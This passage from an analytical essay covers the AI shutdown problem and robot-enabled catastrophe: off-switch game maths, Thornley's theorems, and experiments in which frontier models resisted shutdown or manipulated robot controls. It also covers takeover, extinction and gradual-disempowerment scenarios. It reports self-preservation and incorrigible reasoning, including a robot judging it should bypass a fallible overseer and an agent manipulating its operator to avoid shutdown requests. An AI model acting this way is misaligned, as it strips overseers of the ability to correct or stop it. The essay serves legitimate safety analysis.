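If the robot acts, it can expect E[*u*], the average of the possible values of *u* weighted by their probabilities. If it defers to a person who judges perfectly, she allows the action when *u* is positive and presses the switch when *u* is negative. The result is therefore always the larger of *u* and 0, written max(*u*, 0). This is never less than *u* and never less than 0, so its average cannot be less than the average of *u* or less than 0:

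E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0)

Deferring is therefore never worse than the better of the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that the action might help and might also do harm. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4:

Act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Switch off: 0

Defer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot gains by letting a person decide whether to switch it off, because the person's decision carries information that the robot lacks. A lightning strike would also stop the robot, but lightning is no more likely to strike when the robot's action is bad, so the robot would have no reason to leave itself exposed to it.

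### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision one time in five. She allows a good action with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2, so deferring is worth:

0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 3.2

That remains the best option until she is wrong about 43% of the time. But a robot that is certain the action is worth +10 gets 10 by acting and only 8 by deferring to her, since she would wrongly stop it one time in five. It therefore has a reason to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that bypassing a person is sometimes right. They think it would be irresponsible for a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool to offer the child a big red off switch.

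In this model, a robot leaves its off switch alone because it is unsure what people want, but a robot that spends years with a family becomes less unsure. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated this kind of learning in *Should Robots be Obedient?* Their robot receives a series of orders from a fallible person, infers from them what she wants, and does whatever seems best for her. It eventually serves her better than a robot that follows every order, especially when she makes many mistakes. It also obeys her less and less, until it follows her orders only when they are right.

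A robot that disobeyed mistaken orders would be welcome if its model of what people want were correct. Suppose the model includes cleanliness and safety but not privacy, and a grandfather orders the robot out of the bathroom. No weighting of cleanliness and safety makes leaving the best action, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and stays. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model omits something people care about obeys less than it should, while one whose model includes irrelevant factors obeys more. They recommend that designers err on the side of obedience for now.

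### When the mistake is in the robot

An off switch is most useful when the designers have made a mistake, but that mistake may be in the part of the program that makes the robot defer. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs a game in which the robot has a 10% chance of a sign error in its formula for what people value. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) Half the time, the action the robot is considering has a value of −50 to people, but a faulty robot calculates it as +54. When someone orders the robot to shut down, it learns something about her preferences, puts them into the faulty formula and carries on. This disaster happens in 5% of cases and lowers the average outcome by 2.5. That outweighs all the good the robot can do in the other 95%, because no outcome in the game is worth more than 2.

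Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down when told to, without calculating whether it should. The game's expected value for people is now positive, at 0.9. But if a faulty robot can reach its goal by a route on which the switch does not work, it takes that route.

Designers could try to remove the robot's incentive to avoid being switched off by rewarding it for shutting down. If the reward is large, even a robot that is working properly shuts down and does no work. If the reward exactly equals what the robot expects to lose by shutting down, the robot is indifferent, and any small benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to make it do so. Carey suggests, for example, that the robot might find another use for the switch's parts. He argues that shutdown should depend on one small component that engineers have verified, rather than on all of the robot's reasoning being correct.

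### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved three theorems about why this is hard. They apply to any agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways, whether or not it is uncertain about what people want.

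The first theorem is that an agent will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome where the button stays unpressed, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers the outcome where it is pressed. Here, an agent "prefers" one outcome to another if it reliably chooses the first over the second. An agent with no preference either way would leave the button alone, but the second theorem implies that a useful agent will seldom lack a preference.

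In Thornley's example, an agent can discover from 0 to 5 facts before it is shut down, whether the shutdown comes early or late. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the shutdown time is the same. If it is indifferent between 3 facts with an early shutdown and 3 with a late one, it must prefer 4 facts with a late shutdown to 3 with an early one, because it prefers 4 late to 3 late. There are 36 ways to pair an early outcome with a late one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of them. In every other pair, it prefers one outcome and so has a reason to influence the shutdown button.

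According to the third theorem, an agent that is at least slightly patient will sometimes accept a loss now to influence whether the button is pressed later, and a more patient agent will accept a larger loss. People want patient robots, since an impatient one would never charge its battery before starting work.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that these results do not show that a robot would resist shutdown when it mattered most. Thorstad's dog likes to eat disgusting things but drops them when told to, and a robot might likewise prefer to stay on but still shut down when asked. An urgent request is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, and a robot with any regard for people's wishes would care whether it had defied them. The first theorem, however, assumes that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

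Thornley considered training robots to dislike tampering, but he doubts that developers could be confident they had made the dislike strong and general enough, because they can predict and explain so little about the systems they train. Thorstad replies that this matters only if the robot is otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He gives the example of his dog, which is disobedient but "will not eat me", and thinks a robot that sometimes disobeys is likewise very different from one that would cause a catastrophe despite such a warning.

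Thorstad is right that the theorems give no probability of disaster. But the comparison with a dog assumes that the robot has acquired some regard for people, and people most need the switch when training has failed to produce that regard. The theorems are useful to engineers as a list of assumptions, at least one of which must be false of any robot that does not interfere with its shutdown button.

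Thornley proposes dropping the assumption that an agent always prefers one of two outcomes or is exactly indifferent between them. People often violate it. Someone torn between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician may still be torn after the hospital offers another £100 a year. A robot could likewise have no preference between outcomes with different shutdown times, but still prefer more facts to fewer when the shutdown time is the same. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple programs to have preferences of this kind when collecting coins on a grid. The programs chose roughly at random between long and short games and collected nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose. Thorstad objects that such a program keeps choosing at random however many more coins the longer game offers.

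### Experiments on shutdown

Researchers have also tested whether existing AI models show shutdown resistance, meaning behaviour that prevents or delays a shutdown. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. Each model worked through a series of maths problems on a computer. Partway through, it received a message saying that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it prevented the shutdown and went on to answer later problems.

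According to Thorstad's summary, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction to allow it. When the user's message told them to allow it, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. The models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing orders, than when it was in the user's message. This is a problem for robot makers, who would naturally put a shutdown rule in the system prompt. Across all these variations, some models resisted up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

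Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, attributed the resistance to ambiguous instructions. The models were told both to finish the problems and to allow shutdown, but the instructions did not make clear which took priority. Once the researchers clarified the priority and explained how to comply, three leading models stopped resisting, even when told that a more capable system would replace them. In a small replication published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, OpenAI's o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with the original instructions and in none of 100 with the clarified ones.

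These results are good evidence against a wish to survive, but Schlatter and colleagues attribute the resistance to the unfinished task, and Russell's coffee robot doesn't wish to survive either. The remedy also depends on careful wording. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, an earlier account of the experiment, reports that progressively stronger instructions reduced the resistance but that OpenAI's models often still resisted.

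A family that asks a robot to clear the table won't also tell it how to rank its orders, but the maker could build a well-tested ranking into every robot. That might be enough to make the robot allow shutdown if all its goals came from its instructions. If it had learned an unintended goal in training, the ranking might fail, because the order to allow shutdown would compete with a goal that no instruction mentioned.

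Thorstad adds that the experiment used a single low-stakes task, and that Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that remained after a clear instruction. He considers this far too little evidence to support a prediction about catastrophes.

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a test in which a language model controlled a robot dog that had to patrol a room. The model could see through the dog's camera, and the room contained a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". Pressing the button would shut the dog down at its next action. When the model saw a person press it, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical dog and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. These results are consistent, because with only 10 physical trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Telling the model to allow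 shutdown reduced the resistance in simulation but did not end it. The button worked through software and did not cut the power, so the test provides little evidence about a switch that does.

### Newer models

More recent models appear to comply much more often. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents doing programming jobs and had seven models respond. The requests were of six kinds, including an emergency halt and a warning that the budget had nearly run out. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator.

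In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time, depending on the set of jobs. The rate never exceeded 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but it reached 11.7% on one set for Qwen 3.8 27B, a model whose weights anyone can download. Some failures seem mundane. Kimi K3, for example, responded to the budget warning by writing that it had to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

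In a smaller test without the signature, Fable 5's rate on the same set of jobs rose from 0% to 23%, and Qwen's rose to 47.5%. Biyani and colleagues also hid false shutdown requests in files that the agents read while working. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 requests, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. Robot makers would face the same trade-off. A household robot that stops for anyone will stop for a burglar, but one that distrusts strangers may ignore a visiting nurse who sees that it is about to hurt someone.

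These rates are not directly comparable with Schlatter and colleagues' because the tests measured different things. Biyani and colleagues tested whether a model complies once it receives a request. They point out that an agent would get a perfect score if it manipulated its operator into never sending one. The household robot that omits falls from its log does something similar, because it gives the family no reason to switch it off.

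### Stops that do not depend on the model

A cage around a factory arm protects people whatever the arm's program does, but a robot that works among people cannot be caged. Barez, a researcher at Oxford, argues in *AI robots can go rogue* (2026) that robots controlled by foundation models need an equivalent safeguard. He proposes a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter.

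On a typical industrial arm, the emergency stop cuts power to the motors by opening an electrical circuit. Each joint has a brake that a spring pushes shut and an electric current holds open, so the brakes clamp as soon as the current stops. A broken wire, a common fault, also cuts the current and so stops the arm instead of disabling the button. A separate, simple controller enforces forbidden zones in a similar way. It reads the joint angles or a laser scanner and stops the arm if the arm crosses a boundary. Because the controller does so little, engineers can test it far more thoroughly than a model with billions of weights. Carey recommends small, verified components of this kind.

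The button and the zone are strong protection for a single robot. Anyone who sees the danger and can reach the button can stop the machine, whatever its goal and however clever it is, and the zone works even if nobody presses anything. A household robot is harder to protect against than a factory arm, though. A humanoid that loses power may fall over, perhaps while carrying the grandfather downstairs. It also has to enter the zone around him to lift him, so the zone needs exceptions, and if the model decides when they apply, the zone is no longer independent of it. The button doesn't help against a harm that nobody has noticed, such as a walking frame repeatedly left out of reach. Pressing it also leaves the model running if the model is on a distant server.

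### Fleets and systems people rely on

An off button on a robot works only if someone is there to press it. In a fleet of ten million, many robots would be in locked warehouses or empty houses, and if people stopped 99.9% of them, 10,000 would still be running. Robots that run the same model would also tend to have the same fault, so if one failed to switch off, others probably would too.

A firm would therefore want to stop its fleet remotely. Waymo's update for flooded roads shows how fast a remote correction can be when the vehicles' software accepts it. But a command that passes through the robot's own software loses the main advantage of the emergency stop. Engineers could instead wire a separate radio receiver to the brakes, so that the signal bypassed the model. Anyone who stole the codes could then halt every robot at once, including any that were lifting a patient. Makers would have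 to weigh that danger against the danger of being unable to stop the fleet.

Even a perfect off switch is useless if switching the robots off would do more harm than leaving them on. The off-switch game gives switching off a value of 0, which is reasonable for a robot that tidies a living room. If robots ran hospitals and power stations, however, switching them off might have a value of −25. A person who judges perfectly would then let them take a harmful action worth −20, because shutdown would be worse. The switch would work and the robots would not have resisted, but people would depend on them too much to use it. Trained staff and manual controls would bring the value of switching off back towards 0, but someone would have to pay for them through all the years in which the robots worked well.

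## What a body adds to the danger

According to Premise 5, a conflict between people and machines could escalate until humanity is extinct or permanently without control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage by sending text and commands over a network, which suggests that such a catastrophe might not need robots. Some sceptics conclude instead that an AI without a body cannot be much of a threat because it cannot touch anyone.

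### Harm without a body

A software agent is an AI system that acts through computers and networks and has no body. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reply to sceptics that a body is only one way to affect the world. Software also works through machines on its network and through people who act on its output. For example, an agent that needs a warehouse empty can email the workers a convincing order to leave. Sienicki and Sienicki grant that experiments with language models using software tools do not show that a model could reliably run a power grid.

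In Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, a news report from September 2026, Stuart Russell gives engineered diseases and nuclear war as examples of how an out-of-control AI might kill huge numbers of people. He imagines the AI using robots to spread a disease, but it could start a war through persuasion and hacking alone. He says these fears are not about current systems. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that this year's International AI Safety Report also found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control.

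Russell also thinks a superintelligent machine might use methods nobody has thought of, and that asking people to list those methods is like asking chimpanzees how humans could wipe them out. He may be right, but nobody can test a claim about unknown methods. Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, examined known methods. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered.

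*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer's article in Scientific American, reports that even if an AI launched every nuclear weapon in the world, some people would probably survive and could rebuild the population. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild. But Vermeer's team could not rule out extinction through a combination of diseases or the deliberate release of very powerful greenhouse gases. Both would be immensely difficult and could not happen by accident.

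The RAND team also concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to recruit people and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without human support. It would need the last because killing the survivors would take further work after society had begun to collapse. Software can conceivably meet the first three requirements without a body. The fourth is much harder, since by then nobody would be running the power stations.

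### Why killing everyone might be suicide

AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone in something like today's world would probably destroy itself. Its computers would need electricity from a grid that people operate and repair. Their specialised chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them involves one of the world's most complicated supply chains, with a few key firms at each step. Much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job. The robots in *R.U.R.* doom themselves in much the same way.

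AI Impacts argues that an AI trying to do all these jobs itself could not be confident of succeeding without practice, and that people would notice it practising semiconductor manufacture far more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. The AI might instead persuade or force the existing engineers to keep working, but it would need the cooperation of a great many people in many countries.

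The argument depends on the AI having long-term goals, which it could not pursue if it stopped running. An AI without such goals might not mind destroying itself, but AI Impacts points out that it would also have less reason to seize resources and kill everyone. That outcome would be less likely but still possible, since some people commit murder and then suicide. A reader of the article also fairly objects that it lists the AI's problems without seriously trying to solve them. For example, an AI could stockpile spare chips or keep alive the people it needed.

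Dependence on people therefore gives a far-sighted AI a reason to wait, but no reason to change its goals. Butler described this safeguard in 1863, and it lasts only until machines can do without human labour.

### Self-sufficient AI

That safeguard ends once AI and machinery can maintain and multiply themselves without human labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, proposed calling this "self-sufficient AI". Her test, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, is to imagine that every human suddenly drops dead. The AI systems are self-sufficient if they could still go on making copies of themselves indefinitely.

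At first, robots would only have to keep the existing computers running by mending power lines, replacing pumps and patching roofs. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, refine it into silicon, make the silicon into chips, and build data centres and power stations. Eventually they would run short of something and have to invent a substitute. An AI that could in principle do all this would still not be self-sufficient if people still did the maintenance and there were too few robots to take over. Cotra expects companies to hand over those jobs within a couple of years of AI becoming able to do them, because automation would be faster and cheaper.

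In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation published in 2026, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree widely about when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee, a journalist who has covered driverless cars and delivery robots for years, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

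They disagree first about hands. Lee thinks present humanoids are far less skilled than people at handling objects and, like Brooks, cites the human hand's many touch sensors. Cotra suspects that poor control software limits the robots more than their bodies do, as she thinks it did with driverless cars. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, offers some evidence for her view. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch, and operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. A crude hand can evidently do a lot if the mind controlling it is good enough. It may still be unable to do every job in a chip factory, and robots can't be self-sufficient unless some machine can do each one.

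Lee is more concerned about repair. A prototype humanoid might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. Six years ago, Lee visited a company that makes pavement delivery robots and wrote that the machines seemed about to be everywhere. The company is far bigger now, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though they needed no technical breakthrough. He suspects that maintenance and thin profits are partly why. When Cotra asked whether he would extrapolate if production of good robots were doubling every year, he replied that manufacturing costs fall predictably as production grows, but nobody can predict when a robot will become durable enough to be worth buying.

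How fast robots can multiply depends heavily on how long they last. Suppose each robot can build one other robot a year. If robots last ten years, their number almost doubles every year. If they last only one year, each robot just builds its own replacement and the number never grows.

Some of the knowledge that keeps factories running is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because chips are so profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work the rest out by trial and error. Lee is less sure about the profits, since most of the routine tasks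 in these factories are probably automated already.

Lee's example is harsher than the case Cotra expects, in which the engineers would still be there to answer questions during automation. But some of what they know comes up only when a machine fails in an unusual way, so it would get into training data slowly. The incentive to record it is also weaker for the thousands of unglamorous parts in a power station or a mining truck. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover those jobs, so her answer depends on them being able to learn new jobs quickly.

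Cotra and Lee's last disagreement is over how many robots and people an AI civilisation would need. Cotra thinks millions of robots might be enough, with perhaps a few thousand people for the jobs that robots could not do. Lee points out that if one job at a mine in Chile needs a person, somebody has to be in Chile. He suspects that such jobs, including logging, mining and climbing telephone poles to replace cables, would take tens of millions of people.

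Cotra guesses that today's AI systems also depend on tens of millions of people. She would like researchers to estimate and track the number, because this dependence could stop being a safeguard well before the number reaches zero. An AI that needs ten million people needs something like a whole society to cooperate, while one that needs a thousand could rely on a small group it had bribed, threatened or won over.

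Both forecasts are informed guesses. Lee compares robots with machines that work on public streets, where regulators, pedestrians and thin profits can slow progress. A chip factory has fewer of those obstacles. Cotra's date depends on large gains in general intelligence as well as in robotics. She also considers it possible that a superintelligent AI could design tiny self-copying machines instead of relying on humanoids, though Lee thinks that would take much longer than she does. They largely agree on what to watch, including the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoids. Lee would take a rapid rise in that number as a sign that he was wrong. Shipments are rising fast, but mostly for shows and research, so they don't yet meet his test.

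Self-sufficiency is also a low bar in one respect, because the machines need only barely sustain themselves. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls this adequacy and distinguishes it from parity, when removing the machines from an industry would slow it more than removing the people. The next stage is supremacy, when removing the people would speed the industry up. Chess computers have reached this stage, since a person's advice can now only make them play worse. Cotra thinks that AI with supremacy in producing chips, power and machinery could trivially take over the world, partly because every country would by then depend on an automated army.

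### Robots that build robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how machines might multiply fast enough to matter. An industrial explosion is accelerating growth in which machines make more machines, much as AI research done by AI might lead to ever better AI. Davidson and Hadshar divide it into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, perhaps telling a novice through an earpiece how to wire a factory. In the second, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robots and more factories. In the third, machines manufacture things atom by atom, which in principle would let tiny machines copy themselves very quickly.

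In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill call the second stage "autonomous replicators" and the third "atomically precise manufacturing". They discuss a case for output that doubles every week and the limits natural resources might set. The third stage is by far the most speculative, because nobody has built a general-purpose machine of that kind, but self-sufficient AI requires only the second.

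The speed of the second stage depends on how long a robot takes to pay for itself. Davidson and Hadshar consider a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year:

$100,000 ÷ $240,000 a year = 0.42 years, or five months

If the owner spent all the earnings on more robots, the number of robots could double every five months. This calculation is generous because it assumes that each robot works almost nonstop. Earning $240,000 a year at $30 an hour takes 8,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, which leaves little time to recharge or wait for parts. The calculation also counts only money, but building more robots requires metal, motors and factory capacity. And as robots multiplied, the price of their work would fall. After making their own corrections, Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of about a year or less.

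Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gives an even shorter payback time of six weeks for a $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour. This assumes the robot replaces paid labour for all 168 hours of the week, saving $5,040. If it replaced one person on a 40-hour week, it would save $1,200 a week and take 25 weeks to pay for itself.

Binder's main estimate avoids this problem by looking at what industries physically use. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into aluminium. Companion tables record each industry's buildings and equipment. A method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann uses both sets of tables to calculate how fast the whole system could grow if it put all its output into expansion. Growth is slow today partly because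 new factories need workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Binder removes that limit by treating robots as another product that factories can make.

Output doubles about once a year when calculated from the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, or in well under two years if construction time is included. If half the output went to people's needs, it would double every 20 months. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one. Binder assumes no new technology, which makes the estimate cautious in one way. But he also assumes AI that can do any human cognitive work at a competitive cost, and robots that can do the physical work, which is most of what Lee disputes. The calculation estimates how fast an automated economy could grow, but not when anyone could build one.

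Cotra and Lee's conversation supplies numbers for a rough timetable. Cotra mentions production of about 10,000 humanoids a year, and Lee thinks a replacement for human workers would take 100 million robots or more. Going from the first number to the second means multiplying by 10,000:

log₂(100,000,000 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 13.3 doublings

At one doubling a year: 13.3 years

At one doubling every five months: 13.3 × 5 ÷ 12 ≈ 5.5 years

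The first number is a year's production and the second is a total, but this makes little difference. If factories made 10,000 robots in the first year and doubled production every year after that, they would have made about 82 million after 13 years and 164 million after 14, assuming none wore out. Starting from this year's shipments, over 38,000 so far, would take about two fewer doublings. If Cotra is right that a few million robots are enough, reaching, say, 5 million from 10,000 would take only nine doublings. At one doubling a year, their disagreement about scale therefore changes the timeline by about four years.

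On Lee's figure, Cotra's ten-year forecast would require the number of robots to double about every nine months. But growth might speed up. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If the number started out doubling once a year, and that rate doubled after every third doubling, there would be 100 million robots in about 5.7 years, and by the end their number would be doubling every three weeks. A reader of their essay objects that energy would limit such growth if the factories ran on solar power. A solar panel commonly takes many months to generate the energy used to make it, so an economy powered by solar panels could not double every three weeks unless the panels became far better.

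The start could also be faster, because the first robots need not come from robot-run factories. Humanoids use parts much like those in cars, and the world already makes tens of millions of cars a year. In 1942, American carmakers switched to making tanks and aircraft within months. Binder estimates that a rush of investment could raise robot production from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, though doubling electricity generation would take about four years. Nobody would make that investment until the robots were worth having, so these timetables begin when robots can reliably do most physical jobs.

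Binder and Lee disagree about what happens if people still have to do a few of those jobs. Binder calculates that if people were needed for only one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, because everyone could move to the remaining tasks. That works only if people can learn those tasks and live where they have to be done. Lee raises this difficulty with his example of a Chilean mine. But even if Binder is too optimistic by a factor of five, production could still quadruple.

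Many industrial explosions would be harmless or very welcome. The same robots could build houses and hospitals, and fast growth alone would not make them turn on anyone. Fast growth matters to premise 5 because it would end the machines' dependence on people sooner and leave less time to notice a fault in them. It also favours whoever starts first. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production and four times the weapons. A government that feared falling behind would be reluctant to stop its robot factories for a safety inspection.

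### Extinction and takeover

Robots play a different part in each of three outcomes. In an extinction, everyone dies. In a forcible takeover, machines seize control of the world but may keep people alive. People could also give up control gradually, without any machine seizing it.

The essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that, without robots, an AI could kill everyone and itself, or rule over people by making them do the work. Only an AI that meant to carry on without people would need machinery that could run without them. A machine would therefore need robots to cause an extinction that served its long-term goals, but a reckless or short-sighted machine could cause one without them.

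The argument's extinction scenario requires premise 4. The main objection is that killing the last people is far harder than killing most of them, as the RAND team found. Sienicki and Sienicki add that evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole path. Showing that an AI can break into a company does not show that it could cause a global disaster, and even a global disaster would usually leave survivors who could adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail.

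Planned Obsolescence allows that AI might control the world while people still did essential physical jobs. Lee can imagine a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. He thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, but he doubts that people would put up with it. The strongest objection to the idea that software alone could take over is that people could refuse to cooperate. Miners could strike, engineers could cut the power, and soldiers could ignore orders.

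Robots would weaken that objection. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that those people can question or refuse orders. Robot police would have no relatives among the protesters to give them a reason to refuse, and if they followed a misaligned AI instead of a government, the AI could punish a strike without persuading anyone to help. This ability to use force may be the most important thing a body adds, and it comes well before self-sufficiency, because guarding a power station is much easier than building one.

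A forcible takeover also requires premise 4, almost by definition, since machines that people can still stop have not taken over. The robots would have to keep working while people fought back, perhaps by cutting off spare parts or bombing data centres. Today's humanoids would do badly in such a conflict. Robots that had spent years running the factories and repairing one another would be much harder to defeat, but people would have had many chances during those years to notice that something was wrong.

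### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a third route, gradual disempowerment, which involves no attack. Humans slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as machines replace people in all of them. These institutions serve human interests reasonably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more, though less visibly, that the institutions cannot function without human work.

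A customer can buy a cup of coffee, for example, because farmers, drivers and baristas gain by supplying it, and they gain because she has money, which she mostly earns by working. Pay for labour is about 60% of American economic output, and consumer spending is about 70% of demand. If machines did the work more cheaply, wages would no longer give people that spending power. Companies would increasingly sell to whoever had the money, including other automated companies.

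Governments also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. That need has given citizens leverage, and it encouraged states to provide schools and extend the vote. Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated state to one that lives on oil revenue, which depends less on taxes from its citizens and can often ignore them. Binder reaches the same conclusion from his growth estimates and warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". Software alone could replace many officials and accountants, but people would keep some leverage while states still needed them to fight, nurse and repair the water mains. Capable robots would remove much of that remaining leverage.

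If people lose power in one area, they could lose it faster in others. A company that grew rich by replacing its staff could use its money to lobby against limits on automation and persuade the public that such limits were foolish. People might also come to depend on AI for news, friendship and advice, which would make it harder for them to organise. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of power, in which people stay comfortable but decide less and less, from an absolute loss, in which they struggle to get food or land because machines can use the same resources more profitably. Even a relative loss would be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent, and an absolute loss could end in extinction.

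This route does not need premise 3 or premise 4. Every robot could do exactly what its maker intended and stop the moment anyone pressed its button, but a factory owner who switched off her robots would lose business to a competitor who left his on. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event. The route does require that people cannot collectively reverse the process, even though they could stop any one machine. Humanity could therefore lose control even if the five-premise argument failed at premise 4, because of competition between people rather than conflict with robots.

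One objection is that people would notice and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that such accounts describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline. They show a society sliding into catastrophe without serious opposition, but people have not usually reacted to upheaval that way. Workers may strike, voters may elect a party that promises to ban robots from hospitals, and countries may take different paths. People also respond to what they expect, as when customers who believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social rupture before any such AI exists.

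The objection makes a smooth, unopposed decline look unlikely. It is less reassuring about the outcome, because Jedlička expects serious conflict, and governments in a conflict might automate their armies faster. Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would coordinate against the change, and answer that competition would push aside those who held back, while companies gaining from automation would use their wealth to weaken resistance. Neither side has a close precedent, since no past technology threatened to replace nearly every kind of human labour.

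Another reply is that people could keep their power through ownership and law. They might hold shares in the robot companies or receive an income from taxes on them, and they would still have the vote. Norway has grown rich on oil and remains a democracy, which suggests that good institutions can survive when a government doesn't depend on its taxpayers, provided the institutions are in place first. But Norway still needs Norwegians to teach its children and serve in its army, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state no longer needed people's work. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where people's leverage comes from, people should secure those rights while a general strike could still shut down essential services.

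## Ethical risks short of extinction

If people can always switch robots off, and no fault spreads far enough to threaten humanity, the existential argument fails. But somebody still has to take responsibility for smaller harms, such as a robot leaving a grandfather without his walking frame.

### Who is to blame for a scald

A robot that bathes patients in a nursing home might learn on the job that most of them settle sooner in warmer water. If one patient has nerve damage and can't feel heat in her legs, she won't object when the water is too hot, so the robot might run her bath a little hotter each week until the water scalds her.

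Perhaps nobody is to blame when a robot causes harm, if Matthias (2004) is right in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the principle that blaming people is fair only if they had control, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. It describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it can foresee the results and is responsible for them. A man who burns his house down with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame.

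A machine that learns on the job upsets this arrangement, because its behaviour comes to depend on what happens after the sale. The nursing home's staff could not have learned about the scalding bath from the manual, and the maker could not have predicted it, since the robot picked up the habit from Mrs Hall. If neither had enough control, blaming either would be unjust. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap. One of his own examples is a robot pet that discovers it can save its battery by galloping, and then runs into a small child. He adds that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so these errors are not simply manufacturing flaws. He also thinks people will not give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

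The argument is weakest where it moves from "nobody could predict this" to "nobody had control", because a maker can limit what a robot does without predicting it. Nursing homes already fit valves that stop bath water from getting dangerously hot. A maker that left out an equivalent limit was careless in a familiar way, and so was a manager who told staff to stop checking the water. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate point and says there may be no safer machine to sell. For bathing, there is a safer machine, one that limits the water temperature. And if a robot's model stops changing before it leaves the factory, the maker can test exactly what it sells, which gives it more control than the makers in Matthias's examples have.

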